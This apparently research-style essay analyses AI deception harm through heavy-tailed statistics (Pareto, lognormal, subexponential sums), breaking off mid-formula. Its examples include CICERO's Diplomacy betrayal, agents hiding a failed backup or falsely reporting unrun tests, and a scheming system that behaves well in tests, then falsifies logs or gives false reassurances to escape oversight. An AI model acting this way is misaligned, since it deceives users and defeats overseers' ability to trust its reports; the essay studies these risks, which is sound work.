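# Heavy-tailed severity in AI deception and what dominates the total harm

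## Deceptive acts, their severity and their total harm

AI deception occurs when an AI system causes people or other AI systems to hold false beliefs that serve the system's goal. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) describes how Meta's CICERO did this in the board game Diplomacy. CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England that it would defend England there, and then told Germany that the attack could begin. The damage was a worse position in a board game. Similar behaviour by an agent that handles payments or hospital records could do far more harm, so a count of deceptions doesn't measure how harmful they are.

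Imagine two companies that each run an AI agent a million times in a year. At both, the agent lies in 1,000 runs, or 0.1%. At the first company, every lie is trivial, such as claiming to have read a document it skipped, and wastes $10 of someone's working time. The year's harm totals $10,000. At the second company, 999 of the lies are of the same kind, but in the remaining run the agent conceals that a backup has failed. Nobody repairs it, and the company later loses records that cost $50 million to replace. The harm there totals $50,009,990, about 5,000 times as much, and that one lie accounts for 99.98% of it.

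The two companies have the same rate of deception, but the average harm per lie is $10 at the first and roughly $50,000 at the second. Each lie at the second company did either far less or far more damage than that average, which was also $10 until the failed backup came to light.

The example is artificial because it assumes the disaster. Whether real deployments resemble the second company depends on how harm varies from one deception to the next, and partly on what one counts.

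### What counts as a deceptive act

A deceptive act is one instance in which an AI system causes or maintains a false belief in a way that serves the goal it is pursuing, whether or not it intends to deceive in the human sense. Definitions in the field commonly leave intent aside. Park and colleagues look for regular patterns of behaviour that produce false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than truth, and they do not require the system to literally have beliefs or goals. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, set three conditions: the receiver of a signal acts in a way that benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's. Their account also covers strategic silence, which is why the definition here includes "maintains".

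Plain error doesn't count as deception. A model that invents a citation because it has no real one available is making a mistake. Chen, Fang and colleagues would treat the invention as deception if it became more likely when it benefited the model, recurred in similar contexts, and measurably changed what the receiver believed and did. A chatbot's error about a drug dose could kill someone, just as a lie could, but that death would not count toward the total harm from deception.

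The test of recurrence is hard to apply to some severe deceptions. A deception that happens once, in circumstances nobody can recreate, may do enormous damage and leave no pattern to check. Defining a deceptive act as a single instance keeps such a case in the count, but without a pattern it is harder to prove that the falsehood served the system's goal.

The deception rate is the share of interactions or agent runs that contain a deceptive act, whatever its severity. It depends on how long the runs are. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two US Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, gives the chance of at least one harmful action in a run of T steps as 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, where h is the chance at each step. The same formula works for deceptive acts. If the chance of a deceptive act is 0.1% at each step, about 1% of ten-step runs and about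 9.5% of hundred-step runs contain one, even though the chance per step is the same.

### From acts to events, and from events to a total

An event is all the harm that traces back to one cause, and its severity is the amount of that harm in a stated unit, such as dollars or deaths. An event may include one deceptive act or many. Suppose a faulty update leads a customer-service model to keep refunds low by falsely telling 10,000 users that a refund deadline has passed, and each user loses $50. Counting acts gives 10,000 harms of $50, the largest of which is 0.01% of the total, while counting events gives a single harm of $500,000, which is the entire total. Whether the worst few cases dominate the total harm can therefore depend on whether we count acts or events.

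An advantage of counting by event is that it matches what someone could have prevented, because one repair would have saved the entire $500,000. International bank rules also count by event when they cover losses from fraud, failed systems and similar mishaps. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, which is part of those rules, has banks add up all the losses from an event and subtract recoveries before checking whether the event is large enough to record. If one event causes a loss of €16,000 in one year and €7,000 in the next, the total of €23,000 passes the €20,000 threshold, though neither loss would reach it alone.

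Records of AI incidents do less grouping than this. The AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, merges reports of the same event into one entry, according to TIME. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) likewise removes duplicates from the incidents it found in AI transcripts that users had posted on X. This keeps one event from being counted twice, but if the same flaw misled two users in separate conversations, those conversations could still be counted as two incidents.

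Counting by act can also hide a severe event altogether. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that an AI system that answers queries with safety judgments would need a coordinated pattern of false reassurances across many queries or users to bring about, for example, an escape from human oversight. Each reassurance would be plausible on its own, so a reviewer who scored them one at a time might rate the severity of each as near zero.

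How far back we trace a cause determines which deceptions count as one event. If "the model's training" counts as a cause, every deception by one model belongs to a single event, which trivially makes up the whole total. A workable rule is to group harms by the most specific failure whose repair would have prevented all of them, such as one faulty update or one concealed backup failure. Nagaraj and Lee instead count episodes, each a bounded interaction such as a customer session, and treat a foundation model shared by many agents as a common shock that can affect many episodes together. Either method can work if the calculation keeps the link between harms with a shared source.

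With events as the unit, total harm is the sum of the severities of all events in a deployment over a stated period:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ

Here n is the number of events and each X is the severity of one event. Both are unknown in advance, so the total harm S is the sum of a random number of random amounts. If the severities all come from one distribution with a finite mean and do not depend on how many events occur, the expected total is the expected number of events multiplied by the mean severity. The deception rate helps estimate n once the acts have been grouped into events, but estimating the severities requires separate evidence.

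Banks have for years modelled their operational losses with one distribution for the number of losses and a heavy-tailed one for their size. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this approach suits incidents with AI agents better than the usual methods for loan losses, because harmful agent actions are rare and severe and have no fixed base rate. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave calibration to real data as an open problem.

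They also resist combining harms into a single total. One agent session may leak credentials, misdirect money and break a compliance rule, and they see no defensible way to convert one of these harms into another. Adding up harms still requires a single unit, and the choice of unit can change the result. The event that dominates a total in dollars may add very little to a total in deaths.

### Thin and heavy tails

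Adult heights cluster around a typical value, and the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest (Newman, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*). Fortunes have no such typical size, and the richest person in a room may own more than everyone else there combined. Suppose two people are chosen at random. If their combined height is 4.1 metres, most likely each is 2.05 metres tall, but if their combined wealth is $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000 (Taleb, 2020, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*).

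The tail of a distribution is the part far from its ordinary values. For a thin-tailed quantity, such as height, the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially as the value grows, so each further step of the same size cuts the remaining probability by at least some fixed factor. For a heavy-tailed quantity, such as wealth, the probability falls more slowly than any exponential. If the harms of deception are thin-tailed, a year with extreme total harm is one with a great many bad events, whereas if they are heavy-tailed, it is more likely a year with one enormous event.

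### Coherent scheming and incoherent deception

Coherent scheming is the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal, planned and sustained across situations. "Misaligned" means at odds with what the system's developers or users intend. For example, a system might behave well in tests to gain access to a company's accounts, then use that access for its own purpose while falsifying the logs.

Incoherent deception is local deception without a lasting hidden goal. For example, an agent might tell its user that a test passed when it never ran the test, just to finish its current task.

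Published terms only partly match these two. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals but do not require it to last, so a single misleading statement can qualify. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance (results that scatter from one attempt to the next) rather than bias (the same wrong result every time). In the models they tested, that share rose as the models reasoned longer and took more actions. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But an agent that claims on every attempt that its unrun tests have passed makes an error with no variance, and it need not have a hidden goal.

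Both kinds of deception vary in severity. An AI can scheme over something petty, or give a false test report on the software in an insulin pump.

### The argument in four premises

The case for attending to the worst deceptions, and paying less attention to how often deception happens, runs as follows.

1. The severity of AI deceptions is heavy-tailed.
2. Heavy tails make the worst few events most of the total.
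3. So the average deception rate is a poor guide to total harm.
4. So deployment scale matters mainly because a larger deployment draws more samples from the extreme tail.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and premise 2 is a mathematical one. The other two are inferences, and each could be wrong even if everything before it is true.

Premise 1 would be false if something kept the worst deceptions close in severity to ordinary ones. An agent that can spend at most $100 without approval, and whose actions a person can reverse, has little chance of causing a $50 million loss by lying. Nagaraj and Lee break expected harm into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", or how far the damage reaches. Narrow permissions would limit the blast radius, and a working rollback would limit the severity. If most deployments had such limits, or if people usually caught deceptions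 before the harm spread, the distribution of severity might not be heavy-tailed.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give an early general version of premise 2 in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They write that harm in thin-tailed domains comes from the collective effect of very many events, while harm in what they call fat-tailed domains comes from the largest single event. Heart attacks are their thin-tailed example, since no single day could account for 99% of a year's total. This distinction leaves out differences of degree. Taleb notes in a later book that the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows the normal bell curve, behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and like a very heavy-tailed one when its variance is high. Premise 2 would be false of AI deception if the tail were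 heavy but not heavy enough, or if ordinary events were so numerous that their combined harm exceeded that of the largest few.

Premise 3 would fail if the rate moved together with the number of disasters. Suppose the second company retrained its agent and halved every kind of lie, including the dangerous kind. The chance of a $50 million loss would roughly halve too, as would the expected total. The rate would then be a good guide to the effect of the retraining, even though one event made up nearly all of the harm. Premise 3 holds only if the mix of severities differs between the systems or periods being compared, as it would if one model told many small lies and another told few, but mostly when the stakes were high.

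Premise 4 depends on the word "mainly." A deployment ten times as large has ten times as many chances of an extreme event, but also about ten times as many ordinary events. The premise would be false if the ordinary events caused most of the added harm, or if growth acted mostly by making each event larger. The faulty update that cost 10,000 users $50 each, for example, would cost ten million users $500 million without any additional event. Nagaraj and Lee's common shock works this way when a fleet of agents shares one model, because a single fault reaches more of the world at once as the fleet grows.

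## When a few worst events make up most of a total

Premise 2, that heavy tails make the worst few events most of the total, is true of only some heavy-tailed distributions. Under others, the worst 1% of events contribute less of the total than they would under a thin-tailed distribution. Whether the worst few events make up most of the total depends on how heavy the tail is and, for some distributions, on how many events occur.

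"The worst few" could mean the worst 1% of events or the single largest one. In a deployment with a million events, the worst 1% is 10,000 events, so the two shares of the total harm can be very different. The calculations below cover both and, unless stated otherwise, assume independent events with severities drawn from one distribution.

### Exponential, Pareto and lognormal severities

A survival function gives the probability that an event's severity X exceeds some value x. For an exponential distribution with mean m, it is

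P(X > x) = e^(−x/m)

In an exponential distribution with average harm m, the probability that an event exceeds a given level of harm falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time that level rises by m. If the average event costs $1,000, about one event in 22,000 costs more than $10,000, and about one in 485 million costs more than $20,000. The exponential distribution is at the edge of the thin-tailed class. Wierman's *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* defines a tail as heavy if e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s.

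For a Pareto distribution,

P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^α, for x at or above x₀

where x₀ is the smallest possible severity and α is the tail index. Doubling the severity divides the probability by 2^α, no matter how large the severity already is. With α = 2 and the same $1,000 mean, one event in 400 costs more than $10,000 and one in 1,600 costs more than $20,000. Many real distributions follow this pattern only in their upper tail, and the results below about very large numbers of events apply to them too.

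The mean of a Pareto distribution is αx₀/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less. When the mean is infinite, each event still does finite harm, but the average of the recorded severities tends to keep climbing as the record gets longer, because larger and larger events keep turning up. In practice a cap on severity would eventually stop the climb.

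For a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of severity is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so

P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The physicists Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, point out that multiplying many independent random factors together produces roughly this distribution. Its median is e^μ and its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). At σ = 1 the mean is 1.6 times the median, and at σ = 3 it is 90 times the median. The lognormal tail is heavier than any exponential but lighter than any Pareto tail, and its mean and variance are always finite.

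### The single big jump

The usual argument for premise 2 relies on a property of subexponential distributions. A distribution is subexponential if, for a fixed number n of independent events,

P(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ n · P(X > x)

for large x, with the ratio of the two sides tending to 1 as x grows. The probability that at least one of the n events exceeds x is also close to n · P(X > x), because two such events in one batch are so unlikely. So a huge total is about as likely as a huge single event, and the most likely way to get a huge total is to get one huge event. Probability theorists know this as the principle of a single big jump. Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022), in *Catastrophes, Conspiracies, and Subexponential Distributions*, call it the catastrophe principle.

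An example with two events shows why a large total usually comes from one of them. Suppose their severities are independent and follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a minimum of 1. The total can exceed 100 because a single event exceeds 100, which has a probability of about 2 in 10,000, or because both events exceed 50, which has a probability of (1/2,500)², or about 1.6 in 10 million. The single large event is about 1,250 times as likely.

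With exponential severities of mean 1, the probability that one of the two events exceeds 100 is about 2e^(−100), and the probability that both exceed 50 is e^(−100), only half as much. But many uneven splits, such as 30 and 71, are just as likely as even ones. Counting every split, the total exceeds 100 with probability 101e^(−100), about 50 times the probability that either event alone exceeds 100. A very large exponential total therefore usually comes from two large events.

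The heights and fortunes compared earlier differ in the same way. Wierman shows the contrast within a single family, the Weibull distribution, for which P(X > x) = e^(−(x/λ)^k), where λ sets the scale. The distribution is heavy-tailed when k is below 1 and thin-tailed otherwise. Suppose two draws from a Weibull distribution with a mean of 1 add up to 10. If k is below 1, one draw is probably close to 10 and the other close to 0. If k is above 1, both are probably close to 5. If k is 1, which gives the exponential distribution, every split is equally likely.

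The Pareto, lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull distributions are all subexponential. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) credits Čistjakov with showing in 1964 that subexponential distributions are a subclass of heavy-tailed distributions. The heavy-tailed distributions outside this subclass are mostly irregular ones that mathematicians construct as counterexamples, so the single big jump principle applies to nearly every heavy-tailed model someone might fit to harm data.

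The number of harmful events in a year is random, as is the number of claims an insurer receives. Embrechts, Klüppelberg and Mikosch analyze the total claim amount under subexponential claims in *Modelling Extremal Events*, a standard text on extremes in insurance and finance. If the number of claims has a thin tail, the formula stays almost the same, with the expected number of claims in place of n. This matters to reinsurers because their premiums must keep them solvent after a catastrophe.

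### Bad years and ordinary years

The single-big-jump result applies to totals far above normal. Suppose a deployment has 1,000 harmful events in a year, with severities from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $1,000. The mean severity is $3,000 and the expected total is $3 million. In half of all years, the largest event costs less than about $128,000, which is between 4% and 5% of a typical total, so most of the harm comes from the other 999 events.

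The formula gives a total above $30 million, ten times the expected figure, a probability of 1,000 × (1,000/30,000,000)^1.5, or about one year in 5,000. In such a year, a single event of roughly $27 million or more probably accounts for at least 90% of the total, while the other events add up to about $3 million as usual. *Probabilities of large values for sums of i.i.d. non-negative random variables* (2021) cites a general theorem by Armendáriz and Loulakis showing that, when the total is unusually large, the n − 1 smallest terms behave like ordinary draws from the original distribution.

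The same severity distribution can produce ordinary years in which no event dominates and terrible years in which one event causes nearly all the harm. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) describes this property for subexponential distributions in general as "the sum is dominated by the maximum". That is true only when the total is extreme. For example, a Weibull distribution with k = 1/2 is subexponential, yet among one million events the expected severity of the largest is only about 0.01% of the expected total.

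Someone who cares mainly about avoiding ruin may reasonably focus on the terrible years. An insurer with $10 million in reserves needs to know how it could lose $30 million, even if that would happen only once in 5,000 years. But Premise 2 is about what makes up the total harm, and the single big jump principle doesn't establish that premise for an ordinary year.

The result also depends on independence. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how much dependence is possible before the result fails. In the simplest failure, two events always have the same severity, so each contributes half the total, and the total exceeds x whenever each event exceeds x/2. With α = 2, this makes a huge total twice as likely as under the formula for independent events. The paper also gives an intermediate example in which the result fails but a single large event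 still causes a positive fraction of the extreme totals.

Grouping harms by their cause, as the definition of an event requires, removes the most obvious dependence between events. Some dependence would remain if separate deceptions became harmful for a shared reason. For example, two agents at different banks might each conceal a risky position for unrelated reasons, and one market crash could cause losses on both positions.

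Inferring a heavy tail from one bad total is also risky. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows that the single-jump pattern, in which one term makes up most of a large sum, can also occur with distributions that are not heavy-tailed.

### How the tail index changes the largest event's share

For Pareto tails, comparing how fast the largest event and the total grow with the number of events, n, shows how much the largest event contributes in ordinary years. Among n events, about one exceeds the severity that each event has a 1/n chance of exceeding. The chance of exceeding severity x is (x₀/x)^α, and setting this equal to 1/n gives x = x₀ · n^(1/α), so the largest event grows roughly as n^(1/α) for every α. *On the Extreme Flights of One-Sided Levy Processes* explains that the total also grows as n^(1/α) when α is below 1, but grows in proportion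 to n when α is above 1.

When α is below 1, the largest event therefore keeps pace with the total. Its share varies from one batch of events to the next, but it doesn't shrink toward zero as the batches get larger. The mean of the ratio of the total to the largest event satisfies

E(S/M) → 1/(1 − α)

where S is the total and M is the largest severity. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, credits this result to Bingham and Teugels in 1981, who extended work that Darling published in 1952. At α = 0.5 the total averages twice the largest event, and at α = 0.9 it averages ten times the largest event. The average of a positive quantity's reciprocal is never less than the reciprocal of its average, so the largest event's average share is at least 1 − α in the limit. That is at least 50% at α = 0.5 and at least 10% at α = 0.9, whether there are a million events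 or a trillion.

Darling's theorem covers the most extreme case, in which the tail falls more slowly than any power of x. The ratio of the total to the largest event then tends to 1, so the largest event eventually makes up almost the entire total. Nguyen reports that Maller and Resnick later proved that the ratio converges to 1 in probability only for tails of this kind. *Subsequential Version of Breiman's Conjecture* (2026) extends the theory to distributions for which the largest event makes up almost the entire total only along some sequence of batch sizes, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this.

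When α is above 1, the mean is finite and the largest event's share of the total tends to zero as the number of events, n, grows. O'Brien proved in 1980 that this happens with probability one exactly when the mean is finite. For α between 1 and 2, though, the largest event still affects whether the total comes out above or below its expected value. Under the generalised central limit theorem, deviations from the expected total grow as n^(1/α), as does the largest event.

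A year with one million events, α = 1.5 and a minimum severity of $1,000 has an expected total of $3 billion. The typical deviation from that total and the typical largest event are both on the order of $10 million. The largest event can therefore explain much of the difference between two years' totals while causing very little of the harm in either year. A year whose largest event was $100 million was probably worse than average, but removing the largest event from a typical year would lower the total by only about 0.4%.

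When α is above 2, the variance is finite and the ordinary central limit theorem holds. The total's deviations from its expected value grow as the square root of n, and their distribution approaches a normal one. With α = 3, one million events and the same $1,000 minimum, the expected total is $1.5 billion and its standard deviation is about $866,000. The largest event is typically a little over $110,000, which is too small to explain most deviations, let alone the total. A total far enough above its expected value would still probably be due to one very large event, because this distribution is also subexponential.

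In a deployment of realistic size, the change across these boundaries is gradual. At α = 1.1, the largest event's share shrinks only as n^(−0.09), so ten times as many events would lower it by about a fifth. In real data, this would be hard to distinguish from a share that didn't shrink at all.

### The share owed to the worst events

The share of expected total harm that comes from the worst 1% of events depends on the distribution but not on its scale, so it is the same whether we measure harm in dollars or cents. Embrechts and colleagues study this quantity for insurance and call it a large claim index.

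For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, let q be the fraction of events that we count as the worst. These events start at a severity of x₀ · q^(−1/α). Above any starting point, the average Pareto event is α/(α − 1) times as severe as the starting point, which is also how the overall mean relates to x₀. So the worst events are on average q^(−1/α) times as severe as events in general, and their share of the total is

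q · q^(−1/α) = q^(1 − 1/α)

With q = 0.01 and α = 2, this share is 0.01^0.5, or 10%. The share is q · (1 + ln(1/q)) for an exponential distribution and Φ(σ − z) for a lognormal one, where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q (about 2.33 when q is 1%).

For the single largest of n Pareto events, the expected severity divided by the expected total is approximately

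Γ(2 − 1/α) · n^(1/α − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. It lies between 0.88 and 1 here, so the power of n does nearly all the work. The table gives both measures, with the Weibull distribution included for comparison.

| Severity distribution | Share of the expected total from the worst 1% of events | Expected largest of one million events, as a share of the expected total |
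|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.6% | 0.0014% |
| Weibull, k = 1/2 | 16% | 0.01% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 4.6% | 0.009% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 10% | 0.09% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% | 0.9% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 66% | 27% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 0.008% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 0.3% |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 75% | 3.5% |

The Pareto distribution with α = 3 is heavy-tailed, but its worst 1% of events make up a smaller share of total harm than the worst 1% under the thin-tailed exponential. This is because every event in this Pareto distribution has a severity of at least x₀, which is two-thirds of the mean, so ordinary events contribute a lot to the total. An exponential distribution has many events with severity close to zero. If we subtract x₀ from every Pareto severity, so that severities can also be close to zero, the share of the worst 1% rises from 4.6% to 12%, although α is still 3.

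The heavier tail does make a difference among the most extreme events. The worst 0.01% of events contribute about 0.22% of the total under the Pareto distribution with α = 3 and 0.10% under the exponential, though both shares are tiny. Whether a tail is heavy depends on the limit of very large severities, while the share of the total that comes from the worst events also depends on the ordinary events.

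The two columns of the table can rank distributions differently. The worst 1% of events contribute more under the lognormal with σ = 3 than under the Pareto with α = 1.1, but the single largest event contributes far less. Under that lognormal, the worst 10,000 of a million events cause three-quarters of the harm. To prevent this harm, a company would have to address thousands of serious deceptions, because preventing only the worst one would make little difference.

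The 27% figure at α = 1.1 also needs some care, because it is the average size of the largest event divided by the average total. Downey and Wright proved in 2007, as Nguyen recounts, that for α above 1 this ratio approaches the largest event's average share of the total as n grows, but it does so very slowly when α is close to 1. About two-thirds of the expected maximum comes from the worst 1% of all possible batches of a million events. The largest event contributes less than about 5% of the total in half of the batches, and about 9% on average across all of them. So even at α = 1.1, most of the harm in a typical year with a million events comes from events other than the largest.

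### Lognormal severity and the number of events

A lognormal distribution has a finite mean, so by the law of large numbers the total harm from n events is close to n times the mean once n is large enough, and no single event then makes up much of the total. When σ is large, n may have to be very large before this happens, and until then a few events make up most of the total.

This happens because rare events account for most of the mean. Half of the expected total comes from events whose log severity is more than σ standard deviations above average. At σ = 3, about one event in 740 is this severe, and each is at least 8,000 times as severe as the median. At σ = 5, the proportion is about one in 3.5 million, so a deployment with 1,000 events will almost certainly have none. Its total will usually fall far short of 1,000 times the mean, and its few largest events will make up most of that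 total.

The frequency of these mean-carrying events falls roughly as e^(−σ²/2), ignoring a factor that changes more slowly. A deployment therefore needs about e^(σ²/2) events before it can expect to see them, which gives the condition

ln n > σ²/2

for the total to settle near its expected value. While ln n is below σ²/2, the largest few events dominate.

Molchanov and Panov (2018), in *Limit Theorems for the Alloy-type Random Energy Model*, give the exact version of this condition, using a model from the physics of disordered materials. They let the number of terms and the spread of the logarithm grow together. In the notation used here, the law of large numbers holds if ln n exceeds σ²/2, and the central limit theorem holds if ln n exceeds 2σ². If ln n is below 2σ², the deviations behave as they would for a heavy-tailed distribution with a tail index of

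√(2 ln n)/σ

Both thresholds are limits for large n and large σ, so for a real deployment they indicate an order of magnitude.

| σ | Events needed for the total to settle near its expected value | Events needed for its deviations to look normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | about 7 |
| 2 | about 7 | about 3,000 |
| 3 | about 90 | about 66 million |
| 4 | about 3,000 | about 79 trillion |
| 5 | about 270,000 | about 5 × 10²¹ |

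The same lognormal distribution can act like different Pareto distributions, depending on the number of events. At σ = 3, the formula gives an effective tail index of 1.2 for 1,000 events, 1.75 for a million and 2.1 for a billion. The underlying distribution is unchanged, but a larger sample comes closer to covering the full range of severities that matter to the mean. Under a true Pareto distribution with α below 1, no number of events would be enough to do this.

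Romeo and colleagues found this effect in electronics. The current through a very thin insulating layer varies widely from point to point, and a lognormal distribution describes it well. A few points carry much of the current. The typical total current isn't proportional to the layer's area, although it would be if the layer were large enough for the law of large numbers to apply. They describe this departure from the law as limited to sums with a finite number of terms, though that number can be surprisingly large.

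*Operational risk modeled analytically II* (2015) applies the same mathematics to banks' losses from events such as fraud and failed systems. According to the paper, the usual central limit theorem applies as the number of losses grows if the spread stays constant. The theorem can fail if the spread grows along with the number of losses. This could matter for AI agents, because a company that deploys more of them may also use them for more varied work, from drafting emails to moving money. The variation in severity could then increase along with the number of events, and the total might never settle into a normal distribution.

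### How heavy the tail has to be

On the weaker reading of premise 2, the worst 1% of events must make up more than half of the total. This holds for a Pareto distribution when α is below about 1.18, and for a lognormal distribution when σ is above about 2.33. In a Pareto distribution with α = 1.18, events ten times as severe are about 15 times as rare. In a lognormal distribution with σ = 2.33, about one event in six is more than ten times as severe as the median. Differences this large are plausible for AI deceptions, which could range from a false claim to have read a document to a concealed failure in a hospital's records.

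The stronger reading, that a handful of events dominate the total, requires a much heavier tail. With a Pareto tail, α has to be below 1 for the largest event to keep a substantial share however many events there are. With lognormal severities, σ²/2 has to exceed ln n, where n is the number of events. That means σ has to be above about 3.7 for 1,000 events and above about 5.3 for a million. At σ = 5.3, one event in six would be more than 200 times as severe as the median, and one in forty more than 30,000 times as severe.

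Premise 2 therefore requires a very heavy tail, so showing that severity is heavy-tailed doesn't establish it. Even raising α from 1.1 to 1.5 lowers the share of total harm caused by the worst 1% of events from 66% to 22%, and the expected largest of a million events from 27% of the expected total to 0.9%. A short record of incidents may not be enough to distinguish these two values.

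## How usage, the deception rate and a cap on harm change the total

According to premise 3, the deception rate is a poor guide to total harm. According to premise 4, the scale of deployment matters mainly because more use means more draws from the extreme tail. These claims are in tension, because the rate and the amount of use affect the tail in the same way.

Suppose a deployment has N interactions, a share p of them contain a deceptive act, and each of those acts is a separate event. If the severities are independent draws from one distribution, the expected number of events more severe than x is

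N · p · P(X > x)

When such events are rare, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−N · p · P(X > x))

The table shows the results of both formulas for a million agent runs a year and a deception rate of 0.1%, which gives 1,000 events a year. Severities follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $1,000.

| Severity above | Expected events per year | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving p or N |
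|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| $1 million | 0.032 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| $10 million | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The formulas depend on use (N) and the deception rate (p) only through their product, N · p, so halving either has the same effect at every severity. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) models the aggregate loss from frontier AI as a compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random and each causes a random loss. In such a model, the distribution of the total also depends on N and p only through their product, provided the distribution of losses per event stays fixed. A tenfold rise in the deception rate therefore increases the risk from the tail as much as a tenfold rise in use.

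The two factors can also move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates from noisy public data that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, while use grew so fast that the number of incidents still doubled each year.

### When the deception rate misleads

For two systems with the same amount of use and finite mean severities, the ratio of expected total harm is

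(p₁/p₂) · (m₁/m₂)

where m is the mean severity of an event. The second factor is 1 if both systems have the same mix of severities, however heavy the tail, so the rates can rank them wrongly only if the mix differs.

Suppose model A has a tail index of 1.5, and model B lies a tenth as often but has a tail index of 1.1. Both have a minimum severity of $1,000. The mean severity is $3,000 for A and $11,000 for B, so B's expected total harm is 37% of A's. But B causes more losses above about $316,000 than A does, and about four times as many above $10 million. B is better for a company that can absorb any single loss, but worse for one that a $10 million loss would bankrupt.

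The mix of trivial and severe deceptions can also change within one system if the rate of severe ones can change separately. Suppose the company with 999 trivial $10 lies and one concealed $50 million backup failure could expect the same every year. Training that removes 90% of the trivial lies would cut the deception rate from 0.1% to about 0.01% and save about $9,000 a year. Fixing how the agent reports backups would barely change the deception rate but remove nearly all of the expected harm.

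A severe kind of deception may never appear in testing. If it occurs once in a million runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 0.1% chance of catching it, while a deployment of ten million runs should produce about ten cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict such cases by estimating how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, even when the model usually answers harmlessly. They then fit a curve to the ten riskiest queries and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000 attempts at misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

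This addresses part of the problem with premise 3, because a developer could track the rate of a dangerous behaviour separately from the overall rate. But Jones and colleagues forecast probabilities, not severities. A developer who knew how often an agent would conceal a failed backup would still need to know what the lost records were worth.

### How the worst event and the total grow

If mean severity is finite, doubling the use doubles the expected total. The worst event grows at a different speed. For n Pareto events with a minimum severity of 1, *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) gives the limit

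P(M ≤ x · n^(1/α)) → e^(−x^(−α))

where M is the largest severity. Every percentile of the largest severity therefore grows by a factor of 2^(1/α) when the number of events doubles. For an exponential distribution, doubling the number of events only adds about 0.7 times the mean severity to the largest event.

| Severity distribution | Growth of the typical worst event when events double | Growth of the total |
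|---|---|---|
| Exponential (from 1,000 to 2,000 events) | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| Pareto, α = 0.7 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |

The last column gives the expected total, except in the last row. The expected total there is infinite, so the column gives a typical total instead.

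In the example with α = 1.5, going from 1,000 events to 2,000 raises the expected total from $3 million to $6 million and the median worst event from about $128,000 to $203,000. The change in the worst event would be hard to notice, because in 80% of years with 1,000 events, the worst one costs anywhere between about $57,000 and $450,000. If one company has 1,000 events and another has 2,000 with the same distribution of severities, the worst event across both has a one-in-three chance of being at the company with 1,000.

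When the tail index α is 0.7, total harm grows faster than usage. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) describes this pattern in identity theft, where the number of identities stolen per event had a tail index of about 0.7. Cumulative losses then grow as roughly the 1.4th power of time, so ten years of losses would typically be about 25 times the first year's, even if events didn't become more frequent and security didn't get worse. The average harm per AI deception could likewise rise because the record is longer, so a rise wouldn't prove that newer systems deceive in more dangerous ways.

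The typical total can grow faster than the number of events even when severity has a finite mean. For example, 1,000 events with lognormal severity and σ = 5 behave roughly like Pareto events with α = 0.74, according to the formula for the lognormal's effective tail index. Doubling the number of events would multiply the typical total by about 2.5. Growth would slow toward proportional as the deployment approached about 270,000 events, where the total settles near its expected value.

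### When scale matters mainly through the tail

Premise 4 needs a definition of "extreme". A natural one is any event worse than the typical worst event so far, meaning a severity that one event in n exceeds, where n is the current number of events. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, events beyond that level supply a share

n^(1/α − 1)

of the expected total. Additional use adds harm in the same proportions, so this is also their share of the harm that growth adds. With 1,000 events, the share is 10% at α = 1.5 and 53% at α = 1.1.

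If "mainly" means more than half, premise 4 holds when

α < ln n / (ln n − ln 2)

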